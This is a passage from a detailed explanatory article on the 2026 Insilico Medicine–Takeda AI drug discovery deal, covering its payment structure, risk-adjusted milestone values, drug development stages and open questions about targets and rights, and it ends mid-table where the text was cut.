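# The Insilico Medicine and Takeda AI drug discovery collaboration of July 2026

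## What was announced, and the background needed to follow it

In July 2026 Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with generative AI, announced that it would look for new drug candidates for the Japanese drug maker Takeda. Takeda gets exclusive worldwide rights to develop, manufacture and sell the medicines it selects from the work. Insilico gets about $60 million in project initiation fees, near-term payments and milestones. Further payments could bring the total to about $600 million if the candidates do well, and Insilico would also get a percentage of any sales. These terms come from a two-page filing that Insilico made to the Hong Kong stock exchange. The contract itself is unpublished. No disease or target is named in the filing or the accompanying press release. A target is the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a drug should act on.

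### Dates and documents

Some accounts date the announcement to 1 July and others to 2 July because of the time difference. Insilico Medicine (2026) sent out the American version of the release at 22:16 Eastern time on Wednesday 1 July, when it was already Thursday morning in Hong Kong and Tokyo. The Hong Kong filing and the copy of the release that Insilico Medicine (2026) put on its website are dated 2 July. American accounts use 1 July. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico keeps partnership sprint apace in $600M biobucks collab with Takeda* (2026) mentions a Wednesday release, and WSGR, the law firm that advised Insilico, dates the announcement to 1 July.

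Almost everything public about the agreement comes from Insilico. The company wrote both the release and the filing, which give the same terms in nearly the same words. Takeda's part in the release is a statement by Chris Arendt, its chief scientific officer and head of research. Insilico made the filing as a "voluntary announcement" for the benefit of its shareholders. The exchange takes no responsibility for the filing's contents, and Insilico's auditors did not review them. Insilico did not attach the agreement to the filing.

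Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, then discussed the deal with Fierce Biotech, and the law firm posted a short note about it on 8 July. Insilico Medicine mentioned the deal again on 26 August in its half-year report (*Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, 2026), a press release (*Commercialization Roadmap Validated with Three-digit Million-dollar Revenue*, 2026) and its earnings call (transcript, Insilico Medicine, 2026). Each covers Takeda in about a sentence. The half-year accounts close on 30 June, before the announcement, so any revenue from Takeda should appear only in later accounts.

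The public terms are therefore one party's summary of a contract that outsiders cannot read. The summary is probably good enough for the total sums, since a listed company is accountable for what it tells its shareholders. It is much less useful for learning the number of projects or the exact test a molecule must pass before Takeda takes it.

### The two companies

Zhavoronkov (spelled Aleksandrs Zavoronkovs in official filings) founded Insilico in 2014. He is its chairman and shares the chief executive's job with Feng Ren, who is also chief scientific officer. The company issues its press releases from Cambridge, Massachusetts, but does much of its drug discovery in Greater China. It listed its shares in Hong Kong on 30 December 2025 and raised HK$2.35 billion after costs.

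Insilico is a small company, with 333 employees and consultants at the end of June 2026. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $106.3 million, nearly four times that of a year earlier, and it made a profit for the first time. About 97% of that revenue came from drug discovery and pipeline development, mostly through licences and collaborations with other drug companies. Insilico warns in its half-year report that this business comes "with no guarantee or clear visibility on future revenue generation". None of its drugs is on the market yet. The most advanced, rentosertib, is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico started the last stage of trials for it in China in July 2026.

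Takeda is more than two centuries old and has employees in about 80 countries and regions. Its chief executive is Julie Kim. The company works on gastrointestinal and inflammatory disease, rare diseases, plasma-derived therapies (medicines made from donated blood plasma), oncology, neuroscience and vaccines. In the shareholder letter in its *Business Report*, Takeda (2026) reported core revenue of about 4.5 trillion yen ($28.3 billion) for the year to March 2026. The $60 million in the Insilico agreement is about 0.2% of that, but more than half of what Insilico took in during the first six months of 2026.

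### From target to approved drug

A drug programme starts with the target. Researchers have to show that it plays a part in the disease and that a drug could bind to it. Rentosertib's target, for instance, is TNIK, an enzyme with a suspected role in fibrosis. Chemists then test molecules against the target, and those with measurable activity are called hits. Most hits would make bad medicines because they are too weak, they also act on other proteins, or the body clears them too fast. Chemists improve the hits until they have a few leads, then keep adjusting the leads until one has an acceptable balance of potency, safety and ease of manufacture.

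That molecule is the preclinical candidate (PCC), which Insilico also calls a developmental candidate. The company decides when a molecule is ready, and no regulator has to approve this step. On Insilico's earnings call, Zhavoronkov said the company's standard usually includes 28-day studies in at least two animal species. These are "non-GLP" studies, meaning they fall outside good laboratory practice, the formal quality rules that regulators require for the decisive safety tests.

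The formal tests come next, in the IND-enabling studies, alongside work on manufacturing the drug reliably. An IND (investigational new drug) application is a request to a regulator for permission to begin human trials. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety, often in healthy volunteers. In Phase 2, a limited number of patients take the drug, which gives researchers the first real indication of whether it works and at what dose. Phase 3 trials test whether it works in a group large enough for a statistical answer. If the results are good, the company applies for approval to sell the drug.

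Zhavoronkov cited *How to improve R&D productivity*, a 2010 paper by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug maker Eli Lilly, for the rule of thumb that about 30% of candidates drop out in IND-enabling studies. The paper also includes estimates for every other stage. Because these estimates are old, the table below compares them with a later count of trial results by the US trade association BIO and two partners, *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021).

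| Stage | Typical time (Paul and colleagues) | Share that succeeds (Paul and colleagues) | Share that succeeds (BIO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to hit | 1 year | 80% | – |
| Hit to lead | 1.5 years | 75% | – |
| Lead optimisation, ending in a PCC | 2 years | 85% | – |
| IND-enabling studies | 1 year | 69% | – |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 years | 54% | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 years | 34% | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 years | 70% | 58% |
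| Regulatory review | 1.5 years | 91% | 91% |

By Paul's figures, the whole path takes 13.5 years, and about 4% of the programmes that start it end in an approved drug. Phase 2 has the highest failure rate because it is usually the first test of whether acting on the target helps patients. On the call, Zhavoronkov put the success rate at less than 1% for a drug that starts from a novel target. He gave no source, but a lower rate is plausible because Paul's averages include many programmes against targets that other drugs had already shown to matter.

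Insilico's main claim is about speed. According to its half-year report, its programmes take an average of 12 to 18 months to go from target discovery to a PCC, compared with 4.5 years by traditional methods. (Zhavoronkov told Fierce Biotech nine to 18 months.) Paul's first three stages in the table add up to the same 4.5 years, so the claimed saving is about three years, all in the first third of the path. The remaining nine years are mostly animal studies, human trials and paperwork.

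One example is garutadustat, Insilico's own drug candidate for inflammatory bowel disease. Insilico found the compound within 12 months and named it a PCC in November 2021. It finished two Phase 1 trials around the end of 2024, gave the drug to the first Phase 2 patient in December 2025, and expects the main results of that trial by 2027. Getting from PCC to Phase 2 results will have taken more than five years, which is no faster than Paul's average.

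### Where the Takeda collaboration sits on this path

Insilico's role is to find molecules that meet "predefined scientific and early development criteria". Takeda then takes the ones it selects through clinical trials. In the table, Insilico's work falls somewhere in the first three rows, and Takeda is responsible for the last four. The public description is unclear about where Insilico's work starts and ends. It refers to "promising therapeutic targets" without identifying who chooses them, so the work could begin with a search for a target or with one Takeda already has in mind. The PCC is the natural place for a handover, but Insilico has not confirmed this or said who will run the IND-enabling studies.

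If the handover comes at the PCC, work started in July 2026 and Insilico keeps to its usual pace, Takeda would have a first candidate between mid-2027 and early 2028. With Paul's times for the remaining stages, that candidate would reach the market in 2036 or 2037. BIO's longer average of 10.5 years from the start of Phase 1 to approval would move the date to about 2039.

A new PCC has about one chance in 12 of approval at Paul's rates, or closer to one in 18 with BIO's rates for the trials. These are industry-wide averages, and Insilico believes its candidates are better than average. But Takeda would need several candidates or a good deal of luck to get one medicine out of the collaboration.

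### Why a large company buys discovery, and how the payments share the risk

When a drug's patents expire, cheaper copies take its sales. This recently happened to Takeda with Vyvanse, its drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Takeda (2026) attributed a 1.7% fall in revenue in the year to March 2026 to Vyvanse's loss of exclusivity. Takeda later revised some of that year's figures after a US jury found against it in an antitrust case over another drug (Takeda, 2026). A company in this position needs a steady supply of new drug candidates, and with odds like those in the table, its own laboratories may not produce enough. It can make up the difference by buying from smaller firms.

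A drug company can buy a drug early or late in its development. A late purchase is safer but costs far more. In December 2022, Takeda agreed to pay $4 billion upfront for a drug that the American company Nimbus had already taken through Phase 2. An early purchase is cheap because nobody knows yet whether the drug will work. Zhavoronkov said on the Insilico Medicine call that large companies are wary of novel targets at this early stage and pay well for them only after a Phase 2 trial has shown efficacy. This is one reason the industry distinguishes between first-in-class drugs, which are the first to act on a given target, and best-in-class drugs, which should beat others that act on the same target. Best-in-class drugs carry less doubt about the biology but more about the competition.

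A small firm like Insilico sells its drug candidates because trials are expensive. Insilico has reserved HK$884 million, about 38% of the money from its share offering, for late-stage trials of rentosertib alone. It could not set aside that much for every candidate, and it has no worldwide sales force to sell the drugs.

Buyer and seller then have to agree on a price for something that will probably fail, so they usually split the price into parts that fall due at different times. The buyer owes an upfront payment on signing, whatever the research yields. A milestone payment falls due only if a stated event happens, such as the start of a trial, an approval or a certain level of annual sales. Royalties are a share of sales, and in a tiered arrangement the percentage rises as sales pass set levels. The headline value of a deal is the sum of all its possible fixed payments, excluding royalties.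 The trade press calls this figure "biobucks", with some irony, since most of it depends on events that seldom happen. These categories are easy to mix up. Fierce Biotech called Takeda's $60 million an upfront payment, while Insilico described the same sum as including milestones.

Suppose Takeda takes a candidate into Phase 2 and the drug doesn't help patients. Takeda loses the upfront payment, the milestones it has already paid and the cost of its own studies, but it owes Insilico nothing more for that drug. Insilico keeps what it has received but doesn't receive the larger, later payments. If the drug works, Takeda pays more at each step, but by then it has much better evidence that the money is well spent.

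Insilico also faces the risk that Takeda will drop a good drug. Once Takeda holds the exclusive rights, it decides how quickly to develop a candidate and whether to develop it at all. A company with a hundred programmes may drop one because another looks better that year, and Insilico would then lose the later milestone payments. Zhavoronkov raised this on the call as a reason to license some drugs to medium-sized companies, saying that a very large partner might end up taking a drug to Phase 2 "and then deprioritizing it".

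## How the payments are built, and what $600 million means

In its Hong Kong filing, Insilico Medicine says it "will receive" about $60 million from Takeda in "project initiation fees, near-term payments and milestones". It is also "eligible for" preclinical, clinical, commercial and sales milestones that could bring the total to about $600 million. These later milestones make up about $540 million of the total. Tiered royalties would be in addition to that total.

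"Will receive" is much stronger than "eligible for", so Insilico evidently regards the first layer as fairly safe. But that layer includes milestones, so part of the $60 million is still at risk unless those milestones had already been reached when the companies signed.

### How much of the $60 million is certain

The word "upfront" does not appear in the filing, although Fierce Biotech called the $60 million an upfront payment. If it is one, Insilico keeps all of it even if the research yields nothing. Insilico does use the word elsewhere, for instance in its half-year report for a $115 million payment from Eli Lilly. It had good reason to use the word for Takeda's $60 million too, if it fitted, because investors care most about guaranteed money.

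Insilico described the $60 million in two more ways on 26 August. In its half-year report, the company wrote that the deal "brought approximately US$60 million", which suggests the money had already arrived, though "brought" may just be loose wording. On that day's earnings call (Insilico Medicine, 2026), Zhavoronkov spoke of "about up to $60 million in upfront and near-term milestones", which makes $60 million a maximum. His version fits the filing best because it allows for both a guaranteed payment and some milestones.

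The guaranteed sum is therefore at most $60 million, and probably less. Other deals narrow it down only a little. Goodwin's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), a law firm's survey of life-science licensing, reports that upfront payments made up 3.7% of the value of early-stage deals, which would be $22 million here. J.P. Morgan's *Q2 2026 Biopharma Licensing and Venture Report* (2026) reports that upfront cash was 6% of the announced value of all drug licensing deals in the first half of 2026, down from 13% in 2019. At 6%, the upfront payment here would be $36 million. But the same report gives a median upfront payment of $62 million for discovery-stage deals by the largest drug companies, counting only deals with a disclosed figure. By that standard, $60 million paid entirely upfront would be ordinary.

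Sources also differ on the total. The filing gives "up to" $600 million in its title and "approximately" $600 million in its text. The headline of Insilico Medicine's Chinese press release, *英矽智能与武田制药达成超6亿美元战略合作，以生成式AI赋能多领域药物发现* (2026), gives "over $600 million". Fierce Biotech described the $600 million as milestones alone, which would make the total $660 million if the upfront payment were added, but the filing is clear that $600 million is the total. The other differences could be due to rounding, and none of them affects how much money is certain.

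### What Insilico has not disclosed

Insilico has not disclosed the actual upfront payment, the number of programmes, the size of each milestone, the royalty rates, the length of the agreement or each side's rights to end it.

The collaboration probably covers more than one programme, because the filing uses the plural "project initiation fees" and the summary of the Chinese release mentions several therapeutic areas. If Takeda owes a fee each time a project starts, then some of the $60 million depends on Takeda starting all of them. If its right to terminate lets it leave at short notice, Takeda could stop after a disappointing first project and owe nothing for the rest.

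The royalty rates could matter more than anything else on the list. Goodwin's median royalty rates for early-stage deals in 2025 were 4.5% in the lowest tier and 8% in the highest. At those rates, a drug with sales of $1 billion a year would earn Insilico between $45 million and $80 million a year. On the call, Insilico's head of capital markets, Leah Liu, gave a higher range for most of the company's deals, from high single digits to the mid-teens. At 10%, six years of $1 billion annual sales would earn Insilico as much as all the fixed payments. The headline value excludes royalties, so it understates what Insilico would earn from a big success.

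### A worked example

A big success is unlikely, though. This example gives a rough idea of what the $540 million is worth after allowing for the chance of failure. **The amounts are invented.** Suppose the collaboration consists of a single programme and Takeda would owe $40 million in preclinical milestones, $100 million in clinical ones, $150 million on the first sale and $250 million for reaching sales targets. This split is fairly typical, with two-thirds of the $600 million depending on sales, compared with 64% in Goodwin's early-stage deals.

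The chances for the laboratory and animal work come from Paul and colleagues' success rates, given earlier, and those for the trials and regulatory review come from BIO's. According to CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020*, BIO's rates are based on 12,728 moves out of a trial phase in 9,704 drug programmes.

| Milestone | Invented amount | When Takeda pays | Chance of getting there | Expected payment |
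|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | $40 million | Selection of a PCC | 51% | $20.4 million |
| Clinical | $100 million | Start of Phase 2 | 18.3% | $18.3 million |
| First sale | $150 million | Launch after approval | 2.8% | $4.2 million |
| Sales targets | $250 million | Sales reach set levels | 2.8% at most | $7.0 million |
| Total | $540 million | | | $49.9 million |

Each chance is the product of the success rates up to that point. For a PCC, that is 80% × 75% × 85%, or 51%. To start Phase 2, the programme must also get through the IND-enabling studies (69%) and Phase 1 (52%). The 2.8% chance of approval also includes the success rates for Phase 2, Phase 3 and regulatory review. A drug can't meet a sales target without approval, so 2.8% is also the upper limit for the last row. The actual chance is lower because many approved drugs sell poorly.

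The expected payment, meaning the average over many deals like this one, is about $50 million, or 9% of the $540 million. Even if Insilico also receives all of the first $60 million, the expected total is $110 million, or 18% of the headline value.

The two commercial rows total $400 million but add only $11 million to the expected payment, so the approval rate makes little difference to it. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry benchmark of 10% for success in clinical development, compared with about 8% using BIO's rates. Using 10% raises the expected payment to just $53 million. The timing of the clinical milestone matters more. If Takeda paid it at the start of Phase 3 instead of Phase 2, the expected payment would fall to $37 million.

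Industry averages may be too pessimistic for Insilico's programmes. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports an early sign of a benefit for AI-enabled programmes. If none of Insilico's programmes failed before human trials, and its drugs then succeeded at the industry-average rate, the expected payment would rise to $124 million. This is two and a half times the estimate based on industry averages alone, but still less than a quarter of the $540 million.

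#### Several programmes

Spreading the same $540 million over several programmes changes the range of likely results but not the expected payment. With five programmes, each is worth a fifth as much, but there are five chances of success.

| | One programme worth $540 million | Five programmes worth $108 million each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment | $50 million | $50 million |
| Chance that Takeda pays none of it | 49% | 3% |
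| Chance of at least one approved drug | 3% | 13% |
| Chance that Takeda pays all of it | 3% at most | About 1 in 60 million |

With five programmes, Insilico is very likely to receive some of the money but has practically no chance of receiving all of it, since all five drugs would have to reach the market and meet their sales targets. The second column assumes that the programmes succeed or fail independently. But programmes from one platform probably share some strengths and flaws, so the real odds would lie between the two columns.

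#### Discounting for time

A payment that arrives in 2038 is worth less than the same payment today, because Insilico can't spend or invest it in the meantime. Investors therefore reduce its value by a percentage for each year of waiting. At 10% a year, a common rate for a risky business, a dollar due in 12 years is worth about 32 cents now.

If the PCC arrives after 15 months, in line with Insilico's usual pace, the first sale would come about 12 years after signing, because clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). If Phase 2 starts two and a half years after the PCC, and sales reach their targets five years after the first sale, the expected $50 million is worth about $34 million today. The $400 million in launch and sales payments accounts for less than $3 million of that.

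Milestone payments are also worth more today if they arrive sooner. If the PCC took the traditional 4.5 years and everything after it moved back accordingly, the milestones would be worth $25 million today. In this example, the three years that Insilico says it saves add about $9 million to the milestones' present value. The time saved could be worth far more to Takeda, which would have longer to sell the drug before its patents expire.

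### How much drug companies pay in practice

The most detailed recent figures come from acquisitions, in which the buyer often agrees to pay part of the price later if the acquired drugs meet certain milestones. This part, called the earnout, works much like the milestone payments in a licence. SRS Acquiom, an American firm that represents sellers after such deals close, tracks whether buyers pay these earnouts. *2025 Life Sciences M&A Earnout Achievement* (Wallen, 2025) describes the firm's sample of 466 purchases of private life-science companies. Of these, 342 had an earnout, and 242 had at least one milestone due by mid-2025.

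The headline figure in BioSpace's *Just 9.5% of Life Sciences M&A Milestones Have Been Paid Since 2008* (2025) is too pessimistic because it compares the $9 billion that buyers had paid with the $95.1 billion they might ever owe, including for milestones that were not yet due. For drug companies alone, buyers had paid $6.5 billion of the $34.8 billion for milestones that had come due, or 19%.

That money was distributed very unevenly. According to Fierce Biotech's *Average biopharma biobucks decline, while upfront deal payments rise* (2025), the drug company figures cover 128 deals and 609 milestones. The sellers achieved 22% of the milestones and missed 73%, with the rest pending. They had received no earnout money in 45% of the deals, and three-quarters or more of the potential amount in only 5%. Successful milestones often came early, with 56 of the 136 falling within two years of closing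 and only eight after more than seven years. BioSpace also reports that about a quarter of the deals in the wider sample had payments tied to sales of at least $1 billion, and that these payments made up nearly half of the possible milestone money in those deals.

If Takeda paid 19% of the $540 million, Insilico would get about $100 million, twice as much as in the worked example. But 19% is probably too high for this deal, because the companies in SRS Acquiom's sample were usually further along than this collaboration, which has yet to find its molecules. Buyers in the most recent two years paid an average of $386 million upfront, which they would be unlikely to pay for a drug that doesn't exist yet. The sample also includes only SRS Acquiom's own clients, and it covers acquisitions rather than licences.

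Evidence on licences is thinner. *Drug Approval Rates Grow With Deal Up-Fronts*, an older analysis from In Vivo, covers approved drugs that came out of licensing deals over nearly a decade. Deals with larger upfront payments were more likely to produce an approved drug, presumably because buyers pay more upfront for drugs they have better reason to trust. But nearly half of the successful deals had upfront payments below $25 million, so a small guaranteed sum from Takeda would not be a sign that the project is hopeless.

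Buyers do pay licensing milestones when drugs advance. DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe* lists payments to Chinese developers of $75 million and $60 million for clinical progress, and $20 million linked to sales of fruquintinib, a cancer drug that Takeda sells outside China. Fruquintinib was already on the market in China when Takeda licensed it, so it carried much less risk than Insilico's future candidates. Insilico had realised $308 million of about $11 billion in total deal value by the end of June, but it signed most of those deals in 2026, so its record is too short to be much help.

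### Why companies agree to such terms

A low payout rate doesn't mean the seller made a bad bargain, because a buyer who had to pay everything at signing would offer far less than the headline value. In the worked example, a buyer who trusted the industry averages would offer at most $110 million in cash, and less after discounting. Payouts are also low outside the life sciences, where sellers received 21% of their possible earnout money, according to SRS Acquiom's *2026 M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026).

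Milestones also help when the two sides disagree about a drug's chances. The venture capital blog LifeSciVC has defended them as a way of sharing risk and "bridging the gap in valuation expectations". Suppose Takeda relies on industry averages and values the later milestones at $50 million, while Insilico believes its drugs never fail before human trials and values them at $124 million. They would struggle to agree on a cash price. With milestones, they can sign without agreeing on the odds, and Takeda pays the larger sums only if the drugs succeed.

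I think this is a good defence of the payment terms, but it doesn't justify treating $600 million as the price of the deal. The defence also holds only if the buyer makes a serious attempt to develop the drug. Some contracts therefore require "commercially reasonable efforts", and breaking that promise can be expensive. Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025* describes a buyer that ended a programme with up to $800 million in earnouts. A court found that the buyer had not made the required efforts. In 2025 it set the damages by multiplying each milestone payment by the probability of reaching that milestone, as in the example above. Insilico has not disclosed whether Takeda made such a promise.

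## Who does what, and what is known about the targets

Most of the milestone payments depend on Insilico finding molecules that Takeda then chooses to develop. Insilico has published very little about how this will work. As of early December 2026, neither company had publicly named a target.

### Who chooses the targets

In the English documents, the work takes place "across Takeda's therapeutic areas". The summary line of Insilico Medicine's Chinese press release is a little more specific, mentioning several therapeutic areas selected by Takeda, and 金融界's *英矽智能(03696.HK)与武田制药达成6亿美元的AI赋能药物发现战略合作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, has similar wording. So Takeda chose the areas, but an area such as oncology contains many possible targets, and Insilico has not disclosed who chooses among them.

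In its half-year report, Insilico Medicine describes joint programmes with Eli Lilly on "targets selected by Lilly", but its entry for Takeda covers only the financial terms. On Insilico's August earnings call, Zhavoronkov described two ways of choosing a target in such collaborations. The partner can nominate one, or Insilico can present new biology and let the partner pick from it. In the second case, Insilico may already have some molecules to start from.

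If Takeda nominates a well-understood target, Insilico can go straight to the chemistry. If the target is novel, someone must first show that it matters in the disease. Feng Ren said on the call that this took eight months for "Target Z", an undisclosed target in Insilico's own pain programme. Insilico bred mice without the target and found that they were less sensitive to pain.

Weak signs suggest that Takeda is supplying at least some of the targets. In the Insilico Medicine press release, Arendt credits Takeda with "deep disease biology expertise" and Insilico with "AI-enabled discovery capabilities". Insilico's management also told an analyst on the call that its lasting advantage is in chemistry, because general-purpose AI models are becoming comparable at finding targets. It would make sense for Takeda to bring the biology and pay for the chemistry, but praise in a press release is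 thin evidence of the contract's terms.

### What kind of targets they could be

The companies have not disclosed the number of targets, the diseases or the type of drug. News coverage in July, such as Basira's *Takeda signs US$600M AI drug discovery deal with Insilico* (2026), added no details. Insilico disclosed more about its other collaborations this year. The one with Servier is in oncology, and the one with SK Biopharmaceuticals covers neuroimmune disorders of the central nervous system. Companies normally keep the targets themselves secret because naming one would tell competitors where to look, and Insilico also withholds the identity of Target Z.

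Takeda's list of six therapeutic areas narrows the possibilities slightly. Plasma-derived therapies and vaccines are a poor fit. Plasma-derived therapies come from donated blood and vaccines train the immune system, so neither usually begins with designing a molecule to fit a target. That leaves gastrointestinal and inflammatory disease, rare diseases, oncology and neuroscience. Insilico has its own programmes in all four, so its experience doesn't narrow the list further.

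The drugs are most likely small molecules, which chemists can synthesise and patients can often take as pills. Insilico concentrated on small molecules in its own drug discovery until recently. But its management said on the call that it was expanding into other types, including oral peptides and antibody-drug conjugates (antibodies that carry a drug to particular cells), and expected to name the first such candidates in the second half of 2026. Takeda could have asked for one of these other types.

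#### Known or novel targets

Insilico wrote in the press release that the teams want molecules with "best-in-class efficacy and safety" and drug candidates that are "clinically differentiated". Both phrases imply a comparison with other drugs, which suggests that other companies are also pursuing the targets. In the Hong Kong filing, Insilico describes the drug candidates as "novel" but the targets only as "promising", and a novel drug candidate can act on a target that has been known for decades.

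This would be typical of Insilico's work. On the call, Zhavoronkov counted 33 PCCs to date and described six as first-in-class and the other 27 as best-in-class. Most of these drugs have yet to enter a human trial, so "best-in-class" is still an aim.

The wording doesn't rule out novel targets. The first drug against a new target would count as clinically differentiated because it would work differently from every existing treatment. Zhavoronkov said that many drug companies avoid novelty before Phase 2, but that for a completely unproven target "they may partner with a platform", as Takeda has done here. Most of the programmes probably have known targets, but one or two novel ones would not be surprising.

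### From a target to a candidate

Insilico "will lead" the discovery work, though Takeda's scientists may also take part. The Chinese report describes the two companies as advancing the candidates jointly. Insilico has not disclosed how they divide the laboratory work or whether a joint committee decides which programmes continue.

The software proposes molecules, but people must make and test them. Insilico pays outside laboratories for much of this work. Third-party contractors accounted for $24.4 million of its $49.3 million research and development spending in the first half of 2026. It isn't clear whether Takeda will reimburse such costs or whether the project initiation fees are meant to cover them. If the fees are fixed, Insilico would bear the extra cost of a programme that needs more rounds of chemistry than planned.

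According to the half-year report, an obesity candidate called ISM0676 took 14 months from project start to PCC, and the team made and tested fewer than 200 molecules. The report also covers a collaboration with the Chinese drug maker Hisun, in which Insilico named a PCC eight months after signing. Insilico chose to publicise these programmes, so Takeda's could well be slower.

### The tests a candidate has to pass

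Takeda's acceptance criteria are not public. The phrase "early development criteria" suggests that a molecule needs more than good activity in a test tube, which fits a handover at or near the PCC stage. The closest public guide is therefore Insilico's standard for a PCC.

In the half-year report, Insilico says it assesses five properties. Potency is how little of the drug is needed for an effect, and selectivity is how well it avoids acting on other proteins. Pharmacokinetics covers how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and removes the drug. The safety margin is the gap between an effective dose and a harmful one. Developability is whether the molecule is practical to manufacture and turn into a medicine.

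BiopharmaTrend's *Insilico Medicine Reports Preclinical Benchmarks for AI Designed Therapeutics* lists the usual tests. The last column gives examples of results that could end a molecule's development.

| Test | What it shows | Example of a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme tests | How strongly the molecule binds to the target | It needs too high a concentration to work |
| Cell tests | Whether it reaches the target in living cells and has the intended effect | It binds in a test tube but can't get into cells |
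| Laboratory ADME tests (absorption, distribution, metabolism and excretion) | How the body is likely to handle it | It dissolves poorly, so little would reach the blood |
| Microsomal stability | How quickly liver enzymes break it down | It would be gone within minutes |
| Pharmacokinetic studies in mice, rats and dogs | How much reaches the blood and how long it stays there | Patients would need impractically large or frequent doses |
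| Efficacy studies in animals | Whether it improves a model of the disease, and at what dose | It reaches the target but the animals don't improve |
| 28-day toxicity studies in two species | Which organs it harms under repeated dosing, and at what dose | It damages the liver at close to the effective dose |

The list has no separate test for selectivity, although selectivity is part of Insilico's definition of a PCC. Chemists normally check it by testing the molecule against related proteins. A drug that also blocks several enzymes similar to its target may work well but still cause unacceptable side effects.

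#### Safety margins

In a draft listing document from May 2025, Insilico Medicine reported that the inhaled version of rentosertib reduced lung scarring in rats at a daily dose of 0.485 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. In a separate 28-day study, rats had no toxic effects at up to 20 milligrams per kilogram a day, about 40 times the dose that reduced scarring. Toxicologists usually calculate this safety margin from the amounts that reach the blood, which can give a different ratio. In dogs, the highest dose without harm was 10 milligrams per kilogram. Drugs are tested in a second species because some kinds of harm appear in only one.

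Those toxicity studies followed good laboratory practice (GLP). The non-GLP studies that Insilico runs before naming a PCC test toxicity earlier and more cheaply, so a molecule with a narrow margin can be dropped before anyone pays for the full studies.

A molecule can pass every test in the table and still fail in Phase 2, because efficacy in animals is weak evidence that the target matters in people. Four weeks is also too short to reveal harm that develops slowly, which is a concern for any drug that patients would take for years.

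#### Comparison with rival drugs

If Takeda wants best-in-class drugs, its criteria probably include a comparison with competing drugs. Zhavoronkov said that for crowded targets Insilico sometimes runs safety tests in as many as four species and makes the competing molecules itself. For example, Insilico tested ISM0900, a candidate for cardiovascular disease, against its rival muvalaplin in non-human primates and reported that ISM0900 was more effective.

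Ren described Insilico's candidate against KRAS, a common cancer target, as similar in efficacy to a rival drug from Revolution. That might be enough for Insilico to name a PCC, especially if the molecule has other advantages, but it might not be enough for Takeda if the contract requires better efficacy.

### How a programme can fail at the handover

When Insilico believes a molecule meets the criteria, Takeda still has to agree. Its scientists may repeat the main tests and get weaker results, or interpret the same results more cautiously. Insilico's management said on the call that when the company licenses out a finished candidate, 60 to 100 or more people usually examine the molecule and its data. Takeda's review could involve fewer people because its scientists may have followed the project from the start, but it is still a second opinion from a company that would have to pay for the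 trials.

A molecule might also narrowly miss the targets, for example by meeting those for potency and safety but leaving the body too quickly. Chemists could try to fix this, but a change that makes a molecule last longer can make it less potent or less selective. The companies would have to decide whether to continue, relax the standard or stop. Neither company has disclosed who makes that decision or who pays for the extra work.

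Some failures could be unrelated to the molecule's quality. A competitor might publish strong trial results while Insilico is still working, so that a candidate that looked best-in-class at the start no longer does. Takeda might also lose interest in the disease. Insilico has not disclosed whether Takeda must accept a molecule that meets all the criteria. If Takeda can refuse, Insilico could meet every requirement in the contract and still miss the later payments. Its preclinical milestone payments could then depend on whether they fall due when a molecule passes the tests or only when Takeda selects it.

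A problem in the IND-enabling studies would be expensive for whichever company is running them. Insilico says none of its candidates has failed at this stage, compared with an industry rate of about 30%. That is encouraging for Takeda, but Insilico named nine of its 33 PCCs in 2026, and few of those nine can have completed studies that typically take a year.

### Who owns the molecules

Takeda's rights to a selected drug are worldwide and run from development to sales. Insilico therefore can't keep the Chinese market for itself or license the drug to another company there. Insilico has divided rights differently in other deals. Taiwan's TaiGen Biotechnology has the rights to an anaemia drug in Greater China only, and Hygtia Therapeutics shares the worldwide rights to a Parkinson's disease candidate equally with Insilico.

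Takeda's exclusive rights could come from a licence, with Insilico keeping the patents, or from a transfer of the patents to Takeda. The difference would matter most if Takeda later abandoned a drug. Insilico might get a licensed drug back and find another partner, but only if the contract allows it. Insilico has not disclosed any such right.

It is also unclear which molecules Takeda's rights cover. The English wording gives it rights to therapeutics "selected through the collaboration" but doesn't specify who selects them. The natural reading is that Takeda does. But 金融界 uses the same Chinese verb, 筛选出 (to pick out by screening), both for Insilico's search for suitable molecules and for the therapies Takeda has rights to. On that reading, the rights could cover every molecule that passes Insilico's screening, whether or not Takeda develops it.

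#### Molecules that Takeda doesn't select

No public document shows who owns the rejected molecules, and Insilico's general descriptions of its business support different answers. Its half-year report describes one type of collaboration as "without retaining any IP rights". If the Takeda agreement is of this type, Insilico would keep none of the molecules. In the May 2025 draft listing document, Insilico wrote only that it does "not have exclusive ownership" of intellectual property from drug discovery with third parties, which allows for shared rights. The half-year report also mentions collaborations to explore targets and drug candidates that could join Insilico's own pipeline.

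The announcement describes Takeda's rights as covering only the selected molecules, which is slight evidence that Insilico keeps some rights. There would be little reason to describe them that way if Takeda owned every molecule from the work. But press releases are a poor guide to patent terms, and the contract could easily give Takeda everything.

A molecule that Takeda rejected because its priorities had changed might still be valuable to another company. Insilico could benefit only if it owned the molecule and was free to work on the same target for someone else. Takeda may have insisted on exclusivity for the target, in which case Insilico might own a good molecule but be unable to use it.

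Insilico may learn from the failures even if it keeps no molecules. It says in the half-year report that data from its collaborations help to improve its AI platform. For example, data on a molecule that turns out to be toxic can help the platform avoid similar ones. The companies also have not disclosed whether Takeda allows Insilico to use the data in this way.

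## How Pharma.AI gets from a target to a drug candidate

If Takeda supplies most of the targets, it is mainly paying Insilico for chemistry. Insilico does that work with Pharma.AI, a software platform with four parts. Biology42 covers targets and proteins, Chemistry42 covers small molecules, Medicine42 predicts the results of clinical trials, and Science42 helps researchers draft papers.

Insilico Medicine's *Application Proof*, the draft listing document from May 2025, describes most of the tools. The table lists the main ones in the order a programme would use them.

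| Step | Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
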